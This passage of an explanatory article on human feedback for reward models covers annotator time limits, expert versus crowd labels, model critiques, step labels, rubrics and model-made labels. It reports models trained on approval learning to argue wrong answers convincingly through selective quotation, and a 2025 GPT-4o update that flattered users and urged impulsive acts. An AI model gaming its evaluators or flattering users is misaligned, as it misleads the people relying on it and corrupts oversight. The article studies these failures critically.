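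The researchers also trained the models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. The gap between the reward and correctness therefore seems to cause most of the problem.

### Objections to the experiment

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so reading one in full in three minutes would require about five times the normal reading speed. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers, so readers can find them given enough time. The question-answering result therefore mainly shows what happens when people lack time, and it isn't direct evidence about people who lack knowledge. Longer limits might reduce the effect considerably. But annotators often do work under time pressure. Wen and colleagues point out that users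 who supply public chatbot ratings may spend only about a minute on each, and workers at data vendors describe repeated cuts to their time limits.

The programming reward is also open to criticism because it didn't come from human labels. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests will unsurprisingly learn to pass easy tests. The researchers chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, and the correlation suggests it did so fairly well, but the result is still better evidence about weak tests than about standard training on comparisons.

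It is also unclear whether the question-answering reward models were given the passage. The paper's summary of the training data lists only the question, the two options and the model's argument as their inputs. If the researchers left the passage out, the reward models could not check an argument against the text and could reward only how convincing it sounded. Training would then favour persuasion over accuracy more strongly than in a system whose reward model is given the source. However, the summary may be abbreviated, since the researchers report that the models selectively quoted the passages.

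The models were small even for 2024, and a more capable model might find it easier to raise its reward by answering correctly. Evaluators also judged one output at a time, whereas in a comparison, a second answer that contradicts the first can alert an annotator to a problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of tasks and didn't include evaluators with different levels of ability. The experiment therefore can't show whether experts would have resisted the more convincing arguments, although the programmers were all experienced and still accepted almost half the wrong programs.

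### Users as untrained annotators: the GPT-4o update

A developer can also collect judgements from its users, who receive no training or instructions. ChatGPT users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used this feedback as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

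OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It believed that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and named user feedback, which can favour more agreeable responses, as a likely contributor.

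The checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of judgement. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the model did well on the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give testers' impressions more weight.

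This outcome is more likely with users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings than with annotators' comparisons, because a user rates one response without seeing an alternative. Someone who gives Answer A a thumbs-up for its reassurance about ibuprofen may never learn that Answer B was possible. The user also asked the question because they didn't know the answer, and usually rates the response before finding out whether the advice was good. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

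So missing instructions and missing knowledge both played a part. Users had no instructions to value honesty above agreement, and for much personal advice they couldn't have known whether agreement was good for them, even with more time to study the response.

The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent training data. OpenAI didn't report how the model would have behaved without the thumbs signal, and it called its account, published within a week, an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still regards the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users can often tell when a response has failed them, so this is a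 better reason to use complaints than praise. A thumbs-up for an answer about drug safety shows only that the user was pleased with it.

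## Whether subject experts give better labels

A pharmacist can tell that Answer A about lisinopril and ibuprofen is false, which suggests that experts give better labels. Testing this requires experts and non-experts to judge the same items. Researchers have compared the two groups on science questions, translations, literary prose and ordinary chatbot responses, but only the science questions have an answer key.

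### Science questions that a web search doesn't answer

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-option multiple-choice questions so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, although they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

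Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the non-experts' lower scores, because they spent about ten times as long on a question as Lyu and colleagues' annotators spent on a comparison. But the question writers were trying to create a gap between experts and non-experts, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for the questions users normally ask. Developers often test models on a harder subset, GPQA Diamond, made up of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Human scores on that subset can't measure the experts' advantage, because selecting questions this way guarantees that experts score higher.

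Choosing between two responses is also easier than choosing among four. We can roughly convert the scores by assuming that people either know an answer or guess. The share who know is then (score − 0.25)/0.75, which is 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts. If one response gives the right answer and the other a wrong one, the non-experts would pick the right response 56% of the time and the experts 77%, so even the experts would mislabel almost a quarter of such pairs.

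### Professional translators and crowd workers

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same translations of news articles on a scale from 0 to 6. All the raters were native speakers of the language they were reading. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, some by people and the rest by machines. The table gives the average score and rank of some of these sets.

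| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, best human | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) |
| English to German, best machine | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) |
| English to German, weakest machine | 4.85 (10th) | 3.32 (10th) |
| Chinese to English, first human | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Chinese to English, second human | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
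| Chinese to English, crowd's favourite machine | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |

The gap between the professionals' and crowd workers' scores varied by translation. The professionals scored the best human translation into German only 0.15 points lower than the crowd workers did, but the weakest machine translation 1.53 points lower. The crowd workers marked down the human paraphrase, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think this is because crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

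A separate group of professionals marked every error they found and classified it by type and severity. This group also ranked the human translations first, and most of the major errors they found were mistranslations. Like the false mechanism in Answer A, a mistranslation can appear in a fluent sentence.

The experiment measures the effect of hiring professionals, and their knowledge is only part of that effect. Three professionals but only one crowd worker rated each passage, and the professionals may also have taken more care. Extra ratings reduce random error, but they wouldn't lower the scores of machine translations in particular.

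The same difference could affect demonstrations that annotators make by editing a model's draft. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a study of 11 languages by Castilho and colleagues, in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did and made very few corrections. Castilho's team argued that people untrained in translation may not notice subtle faults and tend to accept a draft that is hard to fix.

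### Trained writers and general readers

A person's training can also change what they like. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers trained at leading American creative writing programmes and three language models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 of the trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

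The paper reports odds ratios, which are the AI passages' odds of winning divided by the human passages' odds. Because one side wins whenever the other loses, an odds ratio of R means that the AI passage wins with probability √R/(1 + √R). For example, an odds ratio of 0.13 means that it wins about 27% of the time.

| What readers judged | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
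| Prompted model, match to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted model, quality of writing | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, match to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model, quality of writing | 58% | 70% |

In the last two rows, the researchers had fine-tuned a ChatGPT model on the author's complete works.

For the prompted models, a majority vote on quality would favour the human passage among trained writers and the AI passage among general readers. A reward model trained on the writers' labels would therefore learn to give low scores to the kind of prose that general readers favour. General readers hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers), but their slight preference for AI prose would still show up in a large dataset.

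The more likely a detection tool rated a passage to be machine-written, the less likely trained writers were to choose it, and features such as clichés explained about 16% of that effect. The tool flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which fits the trained writers' change of mind. General readers split evenly on style between passages by people and passages by prompted models, so they may have missed differences that the trained writers saw. But a preference about quality isn't correct in the way that a pharmacist's judgement of Answer A is. The trained writers had also studied in the same kind of programme as the people whose passages they judged, and may share their conventions.

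### Experts and crowd workers on ordinary prompts

MultiPref, the dataset that Huang and colleagues used to estimate annotators' reliability, comes closest to the usual work of comparing chatbot responses. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with graduate degrees in the relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs, compared with 24% in Nvidia's HelpSteer2.

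Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared labels from experts and crowd workers. The two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so there was often no clear expert verdict. Jha therefore looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

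This may seem to show that expertise changes about one label in eleven, but equally skilled groups could produce the same figure. Suppose that there are no ties and that all four annotators independently pick the better response with probability a. When both groups are unanimous, they choose opposite winners with probability

2a²(1 − a)² / [a² + (1 − a)²]²

This comes to 9.2% when a is about 82%, which is close to the accuracy that agreement rates in earlier projects suggest. Jha also examined MT-Bench, a smaller dataset where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged some of the same pairs. These two qualified groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 pairs where each group was unanimous.

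The groups' overall preferences in MultiPref were similar too. Experts and crowd workers ranked the six models that wrote the responses in the same order, and replacing the experts' labels with the crowd's changed each model's win rate by less than three percentage points. Shifts of that size can still reorder models with similar win rates, and Jha estimates that they would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time.

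MultiPref offers little support for paying experts to judge general prompts, but it doesn't show that expertise is useless. Without an answer key, nobody can tell who was right when experts and non-experts disagreed. A few serious medical errors that only the experts caught would also hardly affect an average over thousands of pairs.

Developers who replace annotators with a language model may get labels closer to crowd workers' than to experts'. Jha had three open models judge MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. In the analysis Jha had chosen in advance, the gaps were smaller, at 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three could be due to chance. Jha suggests that the models may have learned from crowd workers' labels, but couldn't test this without knowing what data they were trained on.

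### What expert labels add to a reward model

Even if experts' labels are more accurate, a developer needs to know how much they improve the trained model. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 is the most prominent public example of a dataset that uses expert annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts, experience as a software engineer to judge code, and fluency to judge prompts in other languages. These three groups labelled 54% of the dataset.

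Wang and colleagues report that their best reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model can identify the better response. Both scores were about ten percentage points above the previous best. But HelpSteer3 also has more than four times as many comparisons as the dataset before it, longer conversations and, for general and science questions, more recent prompts. Any of these changes could have raised the scores. To isolate the specialists' contribution, researchers would need to have generalists label the same pairs and train a second reward model on those labels.

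The specialists weren't noticeably more consistent than the generalists. After filtering, kappa was 0.894 for science prompts and 0.896 for general ones, though the filter would have hidden most of any difference. Wang and colleagues also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists despite having the strongest models. The hiring shows that developers expect specialists' labels to be useful, but it doesn't show how much those labels improve a reward model.

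*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that reward models can learn from experts. The researchers invited scientists to rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. The 6,749 who responded scored the ideas for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The researchers turned these scores into comparisons between ideas rated by the same scientist, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the comparisons using a version of the Bradley-Terry loss.

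On new pairs in biology, this reward model predicted the scientist's preference 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best general-purpose reward model scored 49%, 53% and 55%, little better than guessing. The biology model also beat the 61% rate at which peer reviewers agree on which of two conference submissions is better. That rate is a loose benchmark because it comes from different people judging whole papers, while each of the scientists' pairs came from one person.

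So a model can learn patterns from experts' judgements that it apparently doesn't learn from ordinary preference data. It is less clear how much of this depends on expertise, because the general-purpose models had learned which chatbot responses people like and had not been trained to judge novelty or feasibility. A fairer control would be a model trained on non-experts' ratings of the same ideas.

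The scientists also showed a bias, rating ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true when they resembled their own work. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to give familiar ideas higher scores.

### Claimed expertise, care and clear rules

Developers often have to rely on what annotators say about their own expertise. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested such claims with a task that needs some knowledge of grammar. Annotators read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to several people, an unspecified person, or one specific person. Crowd workers on Prolific who claimed skills in "English language" got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes got 80.8%.

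Hartmann suspects that many Prolific workers didn't take "English language" to mean linguistics. If so, the result reflects a vague profile question more than the ability of linguists. The students' lead is also uncertain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Two of the seven students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped. When the students' and self-declared experts' answers were pooled, the most common answer was right 86.2% of the time, so many individual errors must have been independent.

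Some of the errors came from Hartmann's instructions, which classed "everyone" as plural. Many annotators instead followed the more intuitive rule that a statement about all people is generic. A linguist might have been especially likely to override the instruction, and would have been marked wrong for it. Hartmann later revised the categories.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured more directly how much clear rules can improve agreement. The three researchers, all doctoral students with training in political science, followed written codebooks to classify texts from 14 published studies. For one study, they had to decide whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.27. After they wrote a codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement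 rose to about 0.64.

The researchers had written the new rules themselves and were classifying the same texts a second time, which could explain some of the improvement. But several language models that received only the new codebook reached between 0.54 and 0.64 agreement with the researchers, so the rules must have helped.

Nakamura and colleagues also compared their labels with those of subject specialists for some texts from two of the studies, and with the original annotators' labels for three. They found no systematic evidence that they disagreed with either group more than with one another. This suggests that careful people with general training can sometimes stand in for specialists. It doesn't show that anyone can, because the three researchers were well trained in the broader discipline. Crowd workers using the same codebooks agreed with them much less. Also, when three people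 often disagree with one another, a specialist who knows something they don't may disagree with them no more often than that.

### When experts disagree on principle

In some fields, neither knowledge nor clearer rules produce agreement. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. All three used the same rubric, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality.

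The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. The minimum acceptable value is usually 0.40, and the psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage, and least about responses on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

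Random error can't explain all of the disagreement, because some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach to clinical work. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third paid most attention to the person's culture. Suppose a response to someone in distress immediately gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation. The first psychiatrist might rate it 5 and the second 2, and the average of 3.5 would represent neither view.

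Three psychiatrists are too few to show how divided the profession is, and they judged single replies without the history and body language that clinicians normally rely on. But the study shows that certified experts with shared instructions can produce labels that don't combine into a meaningful standard. If a developer hired three psychiatrists who all put safety first, agreement would rise, but only because the developer had left out psychiatrists with other priorities.

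Experts may also be unable to state the standards they use. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Adding an expert's written criteria to background information about that expert made the model less accurate for seven of the nine and more accurate for only one. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. However, the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, and the model had only 8 billion parameters, so poor recall or a weak model could also be responsible. The study did not measure how often the experts disagreed with one another.

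### When a specialist is worth the cost

Mercor claims an average rate of $86 an hour, about five times the $16 that Lyu and colleagues paid general annotators. For the same money, a developer could buy one specialist's label or take a majority vote among five generalists. The table compares these two options for three kinds of question, assuming annotators make independent errors.

| Comparison | One specialist right | One generalist right | Majority of five generalists right |
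|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 90% | 85% | 97% |
| Question as hard as GPQA's | 77% | 56% | 61% |
| Lisinopril and ibuprofen | 95% | 30% | 16% |

The first row uses made-up figures for a question that a careful reader can judge, such as whether a summary matches a short post. The second uses the rough conversion of the GPQA scores, and the third uses the earlier example in which most non-clinicians believe the false mechanism.

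The specialist is worth the extra cost for two of the three kinds of question. For everyday questions, the five generalists are better value, and clearer instructions could raise every figure, including the specialist's.

No column in the table would help resolve the psychiatrists' dispute, because they disagreed about what a good response should do. The developer has to decide whether the model should put safety or engagement first when the two conflict, and write that decision into the instructions. Clinicians can then judge which response follows it better. A developer training a model to write fiction must similarly choose between pleasing trained writers and pleasing general readers, and should recruit annotators from the group it chooses.

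## Ways to help annotators judge what they do not know

A developer that can't afford a pharmacist for every question about drugs can make the annotator's task easier. An annotator who doesn't know that lisinopril and ibuprofen interact may still be able to check a quotation from the drug label, look up a specific objection or work through a pharmacist's checklist.

### Answers that quote their sources

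In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and supported its answers with quotations. Annotators could check whether the quotations backed up an answer's claims, which takes less knowledge than judging the claims without them.

If Answer B quoted the lisinopril label's warning about NSAIDs and the kidneys, a non-clinician could confirm its main point in a minute. But Answer A could also quote a real source. The ibuprofen packet does set a ten-day limit, and quoting that limit would make the false sentence beside it look better researched. The annotator would have to notice that the quotation doesn't cover drug interactions.

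People often disagree about whether a source supports a text, even with both in front of them. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) uses SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgements of summaries, in which raters agreed with each other 73% of the time on whether an article supported its summary. The model also chooses what to quote, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained defended wrong answers by quoting selectively from their passages.

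### Model-written critiques

A critique shows the annotator where an answer may be wrong. OpenAI reported in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues extended the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), training a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise ChatGPT's programs.

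To train a critic, the researchers needed programs with known faults, so they paid contractors to plant them:

1. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic model on the altered code. The critic was supposed to miss the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.
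3. The contractor rated four critiques of the code, three from models and one based on their own description. The ratings covered whether each critique caught the bug, left out other serious problems or invented problems.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings and used PPO to train the critic against it.

A contractor who has planted a bug in code knows exactly what a good critique must mention. When the code was unaltered, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and critic models trained only on those ratings did much worse.

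The researchers also asked contractors to review code without help. They came from the pool that trained ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.

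For planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The result for bugs ChatGPT made on its own is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's summary of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% as how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

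CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. Other contractors preferred these reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. Even so, OpenAI says trainers sometimes label an answer wrongly after reading about a problem that doesn't exist.

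False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose one answer in ten contains a serious error, and a critic flags 80% of the bad answers and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 answers, it will flag 8 bad ones and 18 sound ones, so only 31% of its warnings will be justified.

A critic of Answer A might point out that NSAIDs can weaken lisinopril. A non-clinician who would not have thought to search for this can now find it on the label. But a critic might also object that Answer B's warning is needless because the two drugs act on different parts of the body. An annotator who doesn't look anything up has no good way to tell which objection is right.

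McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

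This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Some contractors may also have believed false critiques. The researchers could have measured this by showing contractors invented criticisms of sound answers. They also didn't test whether training on assisted labels produces a better model, and they warn that critics could add consistent biases of their own.

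A later OpenAI project gave the critic better ways to check its claims. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer that can read a whole codebase and run programs. With this access, the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The team designed it to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

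Suppose a critic's warning takes an annotator 5 minutes to check, saves 30 minutes if it is correct, and wastes another 5 if it is false. The warning is then worth giving if it has more than a 29% chance of being correct. If checking takes 12 minutes, the chance has to exceed 49%. Annotators working outside their field usually take longer to check a warning, so they need a more accurate critic than experts do.

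Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, so they found many of them worth acting on. Some of the comments they acted on may still have been wrong.

### Labels on single steps

An annotator who cannot solve a problem may still be able to check each step of a long solution to it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave annotators a model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The annotators marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative, or neutral (ambiguous, for example valid but subtly misleading). The dataset has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

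The solutions the researchers chose for labeling mostly had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, so the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of those. In a simulation with model-made labels, choosing solutions at random required about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same results.

The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution, so one step that is probably wrong gives even a long solution a low score. For example, ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08.

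This reward model chose the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right final answer. On more than 200 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer test by training smaller models on identical solutions, which the large step-level model labelled in place of annotators. Step labels still did better. But Lightman and colleagues note that earlier work on grade-school mathematics found little difference in final performance, so the advantage may depend on harder problems or more data.

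An annotator can usually check a step in algebra against the lines above it, but checking a statement about drugs requires facts from outside the text. Answer A claims that lisinopril works on blood pressure, that ibuprofen works on pain, and that the two therefore don't affect each other. The first two claims are reasonable, but the third is false. Labelling each claim separately would draw attention to the faulty inference, but the annotator would still need to know or look up whether the drugs interact.

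Judging whether a step is useful can be harder still. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared two language models' labels for the steps of a system that searches for documents and reasons about them. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the label depended on whether a passage added useful new information. The last figure is imprecise because only 10% of the steps were intermediate reasoning.

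Human step labels are also expensive, so many developers now have models make them. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step several times and combines its verdicts. People then audit a sample of such labels. In *PRO-Step*, researchers agreed with 84% of a model's labels in 50 sample runs. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers corrected 46 of 450 automatic labels, about 10%. They saw the existing labels while checking, so they may have missed some errors.

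Small error rates in step labels add up over long solutions. If 10% of step labels are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of three-step solutions will have every step labelled correctly, but only about 35% of ten-step solutions will. A policy can also over-optimise against a step-level reward model, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out.

### Rubrics

With a rubric, an expert writes the criteria for a good answer once, and a language model applies them to any number of answers. Each criterion has a point value, which can be negative for a harmful statement. A pharmacist might write the following rubric for the lisinopril question.

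| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 5 | No | Yes |
| Says ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect | 4 | No | Yes |
| Says the combination can harm the kidneys | 5 | No | Yes |
| Asks about or lists what raises the risk | 3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the ten-day limit | 1 | Yes | No |
| Says the drugs don't affect each other | −8 | Yes | No |

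The highest possible score is 18. Answer B gets 17 and Answer A gets −7. Grading requires no knowledge of pharmacology, because the grading model only checks whether each statement appears in the answer.

Having a model grade answers with an expert's rubric can save a lot of money. At Mercor's claimed average rate of $86 an hour, a rubric that takes half an hour to write costs $43. If the model then grades 1,000 answers, the expert's time costs about 4 cents per answer. Paying a pharmacist the same rate to read each answer for three minutes would cost $4.30 per answer.

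OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests how models respond in medical conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model grades the responses against them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gehrmann describes using scoring rubrics instead of general preferences as a popular approach to reward modelling.

The grader can misapply a criterion, especially one that calls for judgement, such as whether an article supports a summary. Gehrmann gave several language models the same instructions for this task as the human raters, and the models' verdicts matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. The raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so some of the mismatches are probably errors in the human labels. But a model trained specifically on such labels matched them more often, so the general-purpose models could have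 done better. A criterion such as "mentions the kidneys" should be much easier to apply than "explains the risk clearly".

Rubrics largely remove labelling errors that arise because the person judging an answer doesn't know a fact the expert has written down. But they make the expert's own mistakes more harmful. If the pharmacist wrongly believed that the combination was always forbidden and wrote that into the rubric, the grader would penalise every answer that followed the label. Taking a majority vote among five models wouldn't help, because all five would apply the same faulty criterion. However, a second pharmacist can review six criteria in a few minutes, which is far easier than finding the same mistake scattered through 1,000 comparisons.

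Missing criteria are harder to spot. Suppose a third answer gives all the right warnings but then tells the user to double their lisinopril on days when they take ibuprofen. This advice is dangerous, but the answer could get full marks because no criterion mentions it. Reinforcement learning makes such gaps more serious. Developers can look for them by having experts read some of the highest-scoring answers and add criteria for any faults they find.

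Rubrics also don't settle disagreements about values, such as the one between Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists.

### Choosing which cases experts see

Developers can also save expert time by sending only some items to people. Miranda and colleagues' routing method predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and model labels, and uses those predictions to decide which comparisons go to people and which go to a language model.

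Disagreement between models is a simpler signal. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models from different companies label 6,595 statements by mathematics tutors. The models chose among 30 labels and followed a codebook by two education experts. For each statement, the researchers calculated

disagreement = −(sum of p × log₂ p) / log₂ n

where p is the share of models that chose a label and n is the number of models. The result is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. An even split between two labels gives 0.39.

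The researchers used the disputed cases to improve the codebook, then measured how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other statements.

| How the codebook changed | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | None | 53.4% |
| A model revised it alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions, and a model revised it | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
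| Experts labelled 120 disputed cases with reasons, and a model revised it | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised it themselves over six months | Part of about 300 hours | 57.8% |

Experts were most useful when they judged difficult cases and explained their decisions. Having them check rules proposed by a model took less time but achieved almost nothing. The same may be true of having experts approve rubric criteria drafted by a model.

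The experts had spent six months on the project before the study began, so three hours from someone new to the task would probably achieve less. The study also covered only one project, and the labels were for tutors' statements, not model answers. No group of experts received randomly chosen cases, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from selecting cases by disagreement. In a separate check, though, models were less accurate on statements they disagreed about, which supports using disagreement as a sign of difficulty.

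The method's main weakness is that it can't find mistakes the models share. If all six models preferred Answer A to Answer B, the disagreement score would be zero and no pharmacist would see the pair.

### Human labels as examples for models

Human labels can also show a model how to judge similar cases. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this approach to clean up 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million. People labelled a small "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and collected more data like the comparisons that were hard for it.

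For each gold comparison that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. For each one that it got right with probability p, they retrieved up to 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a correct prediction with probability 0.9 led to only one. The language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this process during its first round. Their initial reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of standard tests. Adding comparisons that language models had filtered without human guidance raised the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models relevant human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

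A second experiment varied the help that human annotators received.

| What annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools, with a strict protocol | 74.2 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that helping annotators leads to a better reward model. The same people labelled all three new sets, so differences in skill between groups can't explain the results. The sets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier check, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation could be due to chance. The 3.2-point gain with the full protocol is much larger than those differences.

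The protocol required annotators to search when a comparison depended on facts. On the lisinopril question, searching would probably have led them to the interaction even if they had no reason to doubt Answer A. Annotators could also consult language models, but the final judgement had to be their own. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of searching from the effect of asking a model, and can't rule out that annotators sometimes simply accepted a model's answer.

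### Labels made entirely by models

Some developers use no human labellers. Banerjee and colleagues' comparison of human and model-made data showed that this can work well for everyday conversation. Specialist material is harder. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine, along with the guidelines human experts had followed.

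The four models without built-in extended reasoning matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from below 50% on one legal dataset to about 85% on another. Asking these models to reason step by step lowered each model's average by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. The two reasoning models did slightly better, but in most comparisons the difference could have been due to chance. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models would probably score higher.

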